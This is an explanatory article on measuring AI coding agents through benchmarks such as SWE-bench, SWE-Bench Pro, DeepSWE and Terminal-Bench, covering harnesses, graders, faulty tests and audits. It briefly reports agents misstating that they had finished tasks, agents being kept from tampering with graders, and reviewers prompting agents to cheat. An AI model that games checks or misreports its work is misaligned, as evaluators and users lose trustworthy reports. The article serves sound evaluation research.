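# How the capability of AI coding agents is measured

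## What exactly gets a score when a coding agent is tested?

An AI coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps, with little or no human help. Companies that build these agents and outside groups that compare them test an agent by giving it a fixed set of programming tasks and counting how many it completes. The set of tasks and the rules for marking them are called a benchmark. The result is usually published as a single percentage beside the name of a model, although the model is only one of several things that produced it. The tasks imitate ordinary work on software projects, such as fixing a small bug.

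Django is free software for building websites, written in Python. Its code sits in a *repository*, which stores the project's files and the history of every change to them. One short file contains the pattern that new usernames must match, which allows only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern marked the end of the name with a dollar sign, but in Python a dollar sign also matches just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break was accepted. Someone reported this in an *issue*, a written description of a fault or a request. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the full repair, which changes two lines to replace the dollar sign with a marker that matches only at the very end of the text.

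A set of changes like this is called a *patch*. A programmer who wants the project to adopt a patch submits it as a *pull request*, often with new tests, which are small programs that run the code and report whether it behaves as it should. A *maintainer*, one of the people who control what enters the project, then decides whether to accept it. Maintainers read the patch, may ask for revisions, and may reject a working patch because it is clumsy or unwanted. In this case they *merged* the patch, meaning they accepted it into the project's main code.

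The same bug is now a test question in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 fixes from twelve Python projects. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), each item contains the repository as it stood before the fix, the text of the issue, the accepted human patch (the *reference solution*) and a selection of the project's tests (the *hidden tests*). The agent gets the old code and the issue and has to write its own patch, which succeeds if it passes the hidden tests. No maintainer reviews the patch, as one would in the real procedure.

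### The parts of an evaluation

A language model by itself only produces text. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a paper on how to divide the blame for agents' failures, describes how that text becomes action. The model proposes a step, and the *harness*, the software around the model, prepares what the model reads, carries out the step and returns the result or error message. To fix the username bug, the model might write a request to search the repository for "UsernameValidator". The harness would run the search, cut the output to a manageable length and add it to the model's next input.

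Harnesses differ in these details. SWE-agent, for example, displays a file 100 lines at a time and checks edits for obvious mistakes, according to Brand and Denain. A harness also includes retries, summaries of long sessions and the rule for when to stop (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together.

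The agent works inside an *environment*, which consists of the repository, the operating system and the installed programs. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail just because of the operating system or the version of Python.

The instructions a model receives can also affect its score. The FrontierCode benchmark is meant to grade whether a maintainer would merge the patch. OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Astra model on it with an extra message that told the model, among other things, to avoid unrelated clean-up and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI discloses this in a footnote on the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, and says that the message resembles one in its own coding product and was not optimised for the test. The message still asked for several things that the grader rewards.

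The *budget* limits time, money and computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that gives the agent five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The full version allows ten hours. Many models have an effort setting, which trades thoroughness against speed and cost. On its launch page, OpenAI reports the highest score achieved at any effort setting.

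A *grader* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It may be a set of tests, a person, a language model with a list of criteria, or a mixture. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, an agent has to fix a flaw that lets people log in with an empty password. Two tests must pass, one for an empty password and one for a missing password. A language model grades the quality of the code, standard checking programs look for errors, and a further check confirms that the security log recorded a blocked attempt. The agent's own claim that it has finished doesn't count, because it can be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of those runs.

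Finally, testers have to combine many results into one score. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) run each model five times at every effort setting, average the five results and publish the average for the best setting. A patch earns a weighted share of the marks on a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, but gets zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would require it to meet before merging. They report that Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 13.4% of the available marks on the 50 hardest tasks at its best effort setting. A complete description of this score would also name the harness.

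A score measures the model, harness, tasks and grader together. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which one model went from 45.9% to 55.4% on the same benchmark when only the harness changed. They observe that people treat a score as a fact about the model when they compare papers, about the benchmark when they track the field's progress, and about the agent when they decide what to deploy. They argue that only the interpretation about the agent is well defined. Even then, the score applies only to the tasks and grader used, so no single benchmark gives a model's real level. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for example, The Decoder reported a score of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, and 29.3% on FrontierCode.

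### What people take the number to show

Strictly speaking, a score describes performance only on the tasks tested. An agent with 80% on SWE-bench Verified solved 400 of its 500 items, nearly half of which come from Django. The engineers who vetted the items estimated that someone experienced could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Brand and Denain judged that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium faults in Python repositories on their own, which is much less than software engineering as a whole. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a statistical method for estimating "generalized accuracy", the success rate to expect over a wider population of similar questions. This estimate does not extend to different kinds of work.

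Capability is what an agent can do under good conditions, with suitable tools, clear instructions and enough time. Success is stronger evidence about capability than failure is. A correct patch shows that the agent could write it, at least if it did not already have the answer. A failure may have little to do with ability. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often failed because they could not operate the tools in the harness. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

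Claude Fable 5's safety rules made it refuse some requests, which an older model could then answer in its place, so evaluators had to choose openly what to measure. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, some tried to measure the new model's capability alone, while others measured the performance a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis did the latter. The older model was used on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index, so the published score combined the results of two models.

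An average also hides how an agent fares over repeated attempts at the same task. Engineers call this the agent's reliability; "consistency" is the safer word, since reliability has another meaning in measurement. Anthropic describes two ways to express it. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts at every task, and that attempts are independent. Over three attempts:

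- at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%;
- all three succeed with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

Suppose another agent always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average is also 75%, but both of its three-attempt figures stay at 75%. A team that can check several patches and keep the best would prefer the first agent, while one that has to use the only patch it gets might well prefer the second, because the team can learn which tasks not to give it.

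A benchmark score is an even less direct measure of an agent's usefulness to an employer, which depends on the work, the agent's cost, how long colleagues spend checking its patches and whether they accept them. *Position* (2026), by Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues at the software-tool company Tessl, compares headline scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with a study of 456,000 pull requests written by agents, of which projects accepted between 35% and 64%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ and a project can decline a pull request for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code.

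### Reliable and valid

*Reliability* is how far a procedure gives the same result when repeated. *Validity* is how far the evidence supports the conclusion that someone draws from the result. The username bug shows that a measurement can be reliable without being valid. When OpenAI probed models for prior knowledge of SWE-bench Verified, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash only the identifying number of that task, and the model reproduced the accepted two-line fix. An agent that wrote down this remembered fix whenever it was given the task would pass on every run, so the measurement would be reliable. But the pass would be no evidence that the agent can find and repair a fault it has never seen.

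The same pass would be equally good evidence that the model remembers the fix. A score is therefore valid only in relation to a particular conclusion, and nobody can certify a benchmark as valid for every purpose. Most people want to conclude that the agent can do some kind of work. For that, according to Jarmak, the benchmark has to match the work, the agent must not have seen the solution before or found a copy of it during the task, and the grader has to reject incorrect patches. Few settled practices exist yet for checking these conditions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

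### Changing tasks and the uses of scores

The tasks have changed along with the systems. HumanEval, from 2021, required a model to write single short functions, which hidden tests then checked. The model needed no repository or tools. SWE-bench, from 2023, used tasks from real repositories, and in 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of those tasks checked by humans. By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores because of faulty tests and models' prior exposure to the answers. Some newer benchmarks contain larger jobs, such as FrontierSWE, which Gorinova and colleagues describe as aimed at very long tasks. FrontierCode, from June 2026, also judges quality, using criteria written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects.

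Developers cite the results in their launch claims. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the best model for software engineering to date". In OpenAI's own table of six coding results, Astra is first on three, and an Anthropic model leads on the other three by about one percentage point or less. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with the claim that it scored highest among leading models on FrontierCode, even at medium effort.

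Buyers are another audience, since NIST lists "procurers" among those for whom its statistical work is relevant. It is less clear how much weight they give to published scores. Anthropic advises companies that build on its models to write their own tests, so that they can assess and adopt a new model in days, while companies without tests face weeks of checking.

Scores also inform safety decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company evaluates dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it needs before release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the framework's "Critical" level for Astra, based on internal coding and cybersecurity results and expert assessments. Such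 a decision requires an estimate of capability under good conditions, because underestimating it is the dangerous error. OpenAI therefore ran cybersecurity tests without the public product's safeguards, although the results would mislead an ordinary buyer, who would use the product with them.

The framework also covers AI's ability to speed up AI research. One of OpenAI's tests for this used 41 real bugs from its own experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs and is below the company's indicative threshold for "High" capability. One bug more or less would have changed the score by 2.4 points.

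## How do benchmarks use a project's own tests to grade an agent?

Programmers keep a collection of tests with a project's code and run it after each change to check their work. Someone who fixes a bug often adds a test that would have caught it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used these tests to grade language models on bugs that people had already fixed.

### From a merged fix to a test question

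Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python projects. A script kept each pull request that maintainers had merged, that mentioned an issue it addressed (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that changed the project's test files. About 11,400 qualified.

The script then splits each pull request into hidden tests, which are the changes to files with a word like "test" in their path, and a reference solution, which is all the other changes. The issue's title and description become the agent's instructions. The script also restores the repository to the version of the code that the pull request was based on.

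A task is useless if its tests can't detect the fault. The script therefore runs them on the old code and then runs them again with the reference solution added. Two groups of tests matter for grading:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference solution. They check that a patch cures the reported fault.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both times. They check that a patch does not break something that used to work.

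Jimenez and colleagues discarded candidate tasks that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install. They also tried to discard tasks whose tests call a function that the reference solution introduced, because nobody could guess the function's name from the issue. OpenAI later found some that they had missed. The final set had 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

To grade an attempt, the benchmark's software takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one older test gets no credit.

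The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of them come from the test files that the original pull request changed, so they cover only the code near the fault. A patch could break a distant part of the program and still pass.

### One task from start to finish

Sphinx is a program that generates documentation from the comments in a project's code. One of its extensions has a setting that controls how lists of a function's parameters appear. A user reported that with the setting turned on, the section headed "Other Parameters" came out in the wrong format. The issue included examples that reproduced the fault, as well as the code the user suspected. The reference solution makes Sphinx check the setting and, if it is on, format this section like the ordinary parameter list.

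Jimenez and colleagues gave the task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for this kind of repair. It had no tools and had to write a patch directly, so it was not an agent in the present sense. But its input included the full contents of every file that the reference solution changed, which was a large advantage. SWE-Llama edited the correct function and made it behave as if the setting were always on.

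That patch might well have satisfied the user who complained, but it would have given the wrong format to everyone who kept the setting off. One hidden test generates documentation with the setting off and compares the output with the expected text. The patch failed this test, so SWE-Llama got no credit for the task.

The test catches this mistake every time, whereas a hurried human reader could have overlooked it. It costs almost nothing to run and applies the same standard to every patch. It also leaves the agent free to solve the problem differently from the reference solution, as long as the output is right. These are the main benefits benchmarks get from using tests. Producing the patch is the expensive part. In June 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), another benchmark, put the cost of a SWE-bench task at roughly $1 to $10.

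The rule that all tests must pass is very strict on large jobs, where an agent can score zero even when much of its code works. *ProgramBench*, described in *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, lets an agent run a finished program and requires it to write a new one that behaves the same way. In results from mid-2026, no model had passed all the tests for any of the 200 programs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for six programs (3%).

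### Screened tasks and larger tasks

The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it was given. As models improved, it became more important to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the tasks. Some tests were too specific, and some issues were so vague that they could reasonably be read in several ways.

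For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three examining each one independently, and kept 500. This screening made the tests fairer, although OpenAI's later audit still found many faults. It also made the tasks less like ordinary programming work, where requests are often vague.

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, aims at bigger jobs and at less exposure of the answers. It leaves out changes of ten lines or fewer, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. The average in the original SWE-bench was 33 lines across fewer than two files. The tasks come in three sets:

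- The public set is open to everyone.
- The held-out set stays private. If a model does much better on the public set than on this one, its developers may have fitted it to the public tasks.
- The commercial set uses private code from start-up companies. Scale AI publishes the results but not the code.

For the public and held-out sets, Scale AI chose projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale AI hopes the legal risk will deter AI companies from training on this code, but they can still get it from the internet. The private sets offer stronger protection, but outsiders can't inspect their tasks for unfair tests.

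Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* also criticises earlier benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues. But *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes SWE-Bench Pro's own instructions as detailed, so the benchmark does not seem to leave the ambiguity for the agent to resolve.

SWE-Bench Pro did not stay harder for long. At launch, the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks, compared with more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was solving about 80% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks.

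### Tasks written for the test

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, uses 113 new tasks instead of repairs that projects have already made. The tasks cover 91 active open-source projects written in TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript or Rust. According to the research group Epoch AI, Datacurve never submitted its solutions to the projects, so an agent can't find the answer in a project's history. The agent also works without internet access.

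One task concerns a small programming language called ABS, which already let users select part of a list or a piece of text by giving a start and an end position. The agent has to add an optional third number, the step, so that a user can take every second item, for example. The task adds a new feature, whereas the Django and Sphinx tasks were bug fixes. Requests like this take one sentence to state but a lot of code to fulfil. Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines, about six times the figure for SWE-Bench Pro.

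According to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, grading still uses two groups of tests: the project's existing suite, which must continue to pass, and new hidden tests written by the task's author. The new tests contain a median of 38 checks per task. They examine what the program does when it runs and ignore how the agent arranged the code, including what it named its functions and which files it changed. For the ABS task, such a test could request every second letter of "abcdef" and expect "ace".

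In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks at its "xhigh" effort setting and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%, both with a simple harness, mini-swe-agent. By then, Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its combined coding index. A later version of the index, in *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, includes neither benchmark.

Terminal-Bench covers tasks that don't always have to end in a patch. The agent operates a computer through the command line, where a user types instructions instead of clicking. The first release in 2025 had 80 handmade tasks, including network configuration, data analysis and games. In the 2026 versions, an agent may have to produce a database, a trained model, a mathematical proof or a musical score. There is no merged pull request to take tests from, so each task's author supplies a program that checks the result.

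Much of the effort goes into checking that program. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes the procedure. The reference solution must score 1 and doing nothing must score 0, the same logic as running SWE-bench's tests before and after the fix. Reviewers then run strong agents on the task and read the records to see whether the agents failed because the task is hard or because its instructions are bad. They also tell agents to cheat, and if an agent can pass by faking the output, the task's author has to rewrite the check.

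During a real evaluation, the software copies the agent's finished work into a separate environment before grading it. The Terminal-Bench team added this step to stop agents from tampering with the grader. The copy also preserves the work, so evaluators can regrade it if they later find a mistake in the tests.

The Terminal-Bench team now maintains the benchmark like software. In August 2026, version 4.0 gave every task an eight-hour limit, because some agents had been failing for lack of time or computing power. The team also reports that it repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, leaving 66. Of the eight, two had become too easy, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions and two had unresolved faults.

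Such changes make it hard to compare scores over time. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 44.5% on version 4.0, both times in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. Evaluators must run the agents again when the first number in the version changes, but only need to regrade saved work when the second does. Artificial Analysis now uses version 4.1, so by this rule only the grading has changed since 4.0.

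The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points. The model ran in Claude Code at maximum effort, and the full evaluation cost about $4,700. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports that the same model scored 87.64% on that older version on 1 October 2026, using the Terminus 2 harness.

Tests can give results other than pass or fail. In June 2026 the team also released three much larger jobs called Terminal-Bench Challenges, one of which is to make the Rust compiler faster. The agent receives the tests at the start, and its score can depend on how fast the result runs as well as whether it is correct.

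### Mined or newly written?

Collecting tasks from a project's history takes little human labour at first. Jimenez and colleagues needed people mainly to set up a working environment for each release of each project, and a script did most of the rest. OpenAI later had to screen the tasks, which offset much of the labour saved. Reviewing 1,699 tasks three times each took about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Tasks written for a benchmark need this labour from the start. More than 100 people wrote or reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0, which had 74 tasks. Park (2026), whose company contributed some of them, found in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* that validating a task was more expensive than building it.

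Mined tasks are more realistic, because somebody needed the change and the maintainers accepted a particular solution. Nobody knows whether the maintainers of ABS wanted the feature in the DeepSWE task or would have merged the reference solution. But mined tasks are not a fair sample of a project's work either. The script selects only changes that someone described in an issue and accompanied with tests, and most pull requests do not meet those conditions.

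Mined tasks, however, carry a greater risk of exposure than newly written ones. The accepted fix for a mined task is usually public for years before an agent attempts it, and it may be in the model's training data. A new task starts with no published answer, but this protection weakens once people share solutions, as happened with the two tasks that Terminal-Bench removed. Jimenez and colleagues proposed instead to keep mining issues that are newer than the models. This would be cheaper than commissioning new tasks, but it would also bring in new unfair tests.

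A task is fair if its instructions contain everything that the tests require. The programmer who wrote the tests in a pull request had one solution in mind and no reason to consider what a stranger could work out from the issue. The pull request may also have done more than the issue requested. Someone writing a new task can try to match the tests to the instructions, but doesn't always succeed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even after the stricter checks for version 3.0, Snorkel AI's reviewer found a few tasks that were impossible to solve as written.

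Written tasks are probably better for comparing the newest models, because prior exposure to tasks can distort the whole ranking. A company that wants to know whether an agent can handle its backlog of bugs may learn more from recent tasks mined from its own repositories, which the public has never seen.

### Work that the tests do not measure

In all these benchmarks, somebody has already decided what the agent should build. A programmer who receives an unclear issue can ask the person who wrote it, discuss alternatives or argue that the change is a bad idea. The agent gets a fixed text and has to produce something that passes the tests. Brief instructions, like those in DeepSWE, do not fully restore the work of deciding what to build. In the ABS task, for example, someone must decide what a negative step should do. If the tests cover that case, the task's author has to settle it in the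 instructions or rely on an obvious convention; otherwise, the agent's decision doesn't affect the score.

Tests of behaviour also give the same mark to a neat patch and a clumsy one. Jimenez and colleagues examined 11 attempts by SWE-Llama and Claude 2 and noticed that the models tended to write basic code and ignore useful functions already in the project. The human patches often improved the structure of the code and prevented future problems. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but a test that only checks output still doesn't measure this difference. FrontierCode addresses this by adding maintainers' criteria to the grading.

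Poor structure usually causes problems later, when another programmer has to change the code. In most of these benchmarks, the task ends as soon as the tests have run, so an agent never has to build on its earlier decisions. SlopCode Bench, one of the newer benchmarks in Snorkel AI's list, is meant to measure these later problems by changing the requirements during the task.

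## How often do the tests give the wrong verdict?

A benchmark's tests measure only whether the patched program behaves as requested, and they can get that wrong too. Failing a correct patch is a *wrong rejection*, and passing an incorrect one is a *wrong acceptance*. Both mistakes usually go unnoticed because nobody reads the patch.

Most wrong verdicts come from tests that programmers wrote with one solution in mind. Such tests do little harm within a project, because if someone improves the code and a test fails over an old name or message, the team can update the test. In a benchmark, the failure stands and the solution is marked wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, adds that people in open-source projects often settle what a change should do in long discussions, so the issue, the merged code and the tests do not always match.

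The engineers who screened 1,699 tasks for SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions, according to *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating graders automatically.

### Four faults

OpenAI's July report sorts faulty tasks into four groups:

- *Overly strict tests* require details of the code that the instructions never mention.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
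- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested change, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

OpenAI's February 2026 report used different names for two of these. It called overly strict tests "narrow", and it called tests "wide" if they checked for something the prompt didn't specify. The newer term, "underspecified prompts", places the fault in the instructions, but an evaluator can repair such a task either by stating the missing requirement or by deleting the test for it.

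The task pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified has an overly strict test. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The accepted fix adds a function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests load that function, although the issue never mentions it. An agent can get the diagrams right and still fail, because the test file stops with an error if the patch has no function with that name.

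The tests for the task sympy-18199 check for fixes that the instructions don't mention. SymPy is a Python library for mathematics, and one of its functions solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The issue given to the agent reports that this function misses the solution zero when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The original pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In its own runs, OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

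SWE-Bench Pro has examples of the remaining faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

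Occasionally the tests are wrong. The LessWrong audit found a task whose tests date from when the project had a bug that made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of". One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is "true", but the test passes only if the program returns "false".

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its February audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault any of them flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. By OpenAI's percentages, 49 tasks had overly strict tests, 26 tested behaviour the instructions left out, and seven had other problems.

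The 59.4% refers to 82 of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, and those 82 are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the full number of faulty tasks could be higher. The unaudited tasks are unlikely to have faults that make them nearly impossible, because o3 kept solving them. But low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, so the audit would tend to miss tasks with that fault.

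In June 2025, Brand and Denain of Epoch AI had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the same share (35%) of all 85 were invalid, those tasks would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Assuming the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

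Brand and Denain deliberately judged the tasks strictly, so leniency is unlikely to explain their lower estimate. OpenAI examined more than three times as many tasks, and six reviewers are more likely than two to notice an unfair requirement. Only a minority of the tasks are faulty by either estimate, but they matter most when scores are high. An agent that scores 80% has failed 100 tasks, and many of those could be among the 82 faulty ones.

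### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its July audit covered the 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' earlier attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined these:

- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected each repository and could run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
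- In the human review, five engineers examined each task, forming their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. This time it did not name a replacement and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

Part of the gap between 200 and 249 comes from low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a cleaned-up version, applies a stricter standard and reports repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). Many of the repaired tasks may have been usable before. Tasks can be broken to different degrees, so a percentage of broken tasks means little without the rule that the reviewers applied.

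OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra (2026) criticises this omission in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, and wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks.

### How can a model pass broken tasks?

By the time of the audit, the top score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so even a model that solved all of those must have passed about 75 broken tasks to get this score, which adds about ten percentage points. The minimum number of broken tasks passed is 56 using the agent-assisted count and 105 using the engineers' count.

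Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The LessWrong audit found that they were common and that many barely checked the requested function. But OpenAI's figures suggest that they don't explain all of the passes. The engineers' 9.4% is about 69 tasks, so even if the model passed all of them, at least 36 of the 105 passes must come from tasks with a different main fault. The same subtraction for the agent-assisted review leaves at least 26 of 56. These numbers are rough because the engineers often found several faults in one task, and a task with a misleading prompt may also have lenient tests.

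Some of the remaining passes could be legitimate. An agent may happen to choose the name that a strict test requires, and SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to its instructions so that agents have less to guess. Memorisation is the other likely explanation, since a model that saw the accepted fix in training may know a name or requirement that the instructions leave out. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged signs of memorisation on this benchmark in notes to their own scores.

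### Checking verdicts instead of tasks

OpenAI's reviewers judged whether each task was fair, while Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, judged whether the tests gave the right verdict on patches that agents had written. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE. Ten model configurations attempted each task three times, for a total of 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then assessed whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its verdicts with those of the tests.

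| | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The random sample is an advantage over OpenAI's audits, which began with suspicious tasks and could miss faults elsewhere. But 30 tasks is a small sample, and one bad task can affect 30 attempts. The judge was a language model, so some of the errors in the table may be its own. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it was comparing a competitor's benchmark with its own.

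The percentages are also ambiguous. VentureBeat's wording suggests that the tests rejected 24% of correct patches, but 24% may instead be the share of all attempts that were wrongly rejected. Under either reading, no agent could score above 76% if the same rate applied to every model, yet the top model scored 80.3%. The tests must have wrongly rejected that model's patches less often than those of the models in Datacurve's sample, perhaps because it knew or guessed more of the unstated details.

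DeepSWE's tests also accept some incomplete solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took the reference solution for each of 106 DeepSWE tasks and removed one block of changes at a time. On 36 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. They still consider DeepSWE's tests the strongest of those they examined.

The finding that a third of the tasks have gaps in their tests is consistent with a wrong-acceptance rate of 0.3%. Zhang, Bai and colleagues showed that a bad patch could pass the tests, while Datacurve estimated how often agents had submitted such a patch. An agent that tries to complete the whole task may never leave out the part that the tests fail to check. The gaps would matter more if developers trained a model against these tests, because training rewards any patch that passes.

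### What wrong verdicts do to a score

Suppose an agent really solves a share *q* of the tasks, meaning that its patches behave as requested, whether or not a maintainer would merge them. Let *a* be the share of its correct patches that the tests reject and *b* the share of its incorrect patches that they accept. Then:

observed rate = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

The agent gets credit for its correct patches except those that the tests reject, plus the incorrect patches that slip through. Take *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05 as an illustration:

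- An agent that solves 60% of the tasks scores 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.53, or 53%.
- An agent that solves 80% scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.69, or 69%.

Both scores are too low, and the 20-point difference between the agents has shrunk to 16. A perfect agent would score 85%. As agents approach that ceiling, progress seems to stall even if they keep improving. OpenAI began its February audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, after the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

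If *a* and *b* were known, anyone could calculate the true rate from the observed one: q = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b). For an observed 53%, this gives 0.48 / 0.80, which is the true 60%. OpenAI's audits don't supply *a* and *b* because they count faulty tasks, and a faulty task may still give the right verdict on some patches. Datacurve's figures are closer to what is needed, but only if one is a share of the correct patches and the other a share of the incorrect patches.

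The larger problem is that *a* and *b* can differ between agents. Suppose one agent solves 75% of the tasks, but the tests reject 20% of its correct patches because it writes unusual code. Another solves 70%, but the tests reject only 5% of its correct patches because it remembers the names in the original projects. With *b* at 0.05 for both, the better agent scores about 61% and the other 68%.

Real rankings seem to survive some of these errors. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with chains of dependent tasks. In 25 of its 98 graded milestones, a test depended on a name or file path that the instructions did not give and an agent could not infer. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the fault. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but the overall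 ranking held up when Ding removed those tests.

Ding also looked at four other benchmarks and found that how often the fault occurs depends on how people build the tasks. It affected a third or more of the tasks whose instructions came from release notes or a language model's summary, but almost none of those that people had screened or written to match the tests.

### Remedies from software testing

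The simplest remedy for weak tests is to write more of them. In 2023, Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval, the benchmark of single short functions. Their version, EvalPlus, had 80 times as many tests and lowered models' scores by up to 28.9% (Estevam, 2026, *TEA-Bench-BR*). Much of the code that had passed the original tests failed on inputs they didn't cover.

Whole repositories already come with some extra tests, in the test files that SWE-bench does not run. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues in which some patches that passed SWE-bench's tests failed these extra ones. To check patches further, somebody has to write new tests and decide what the right behaviour is.

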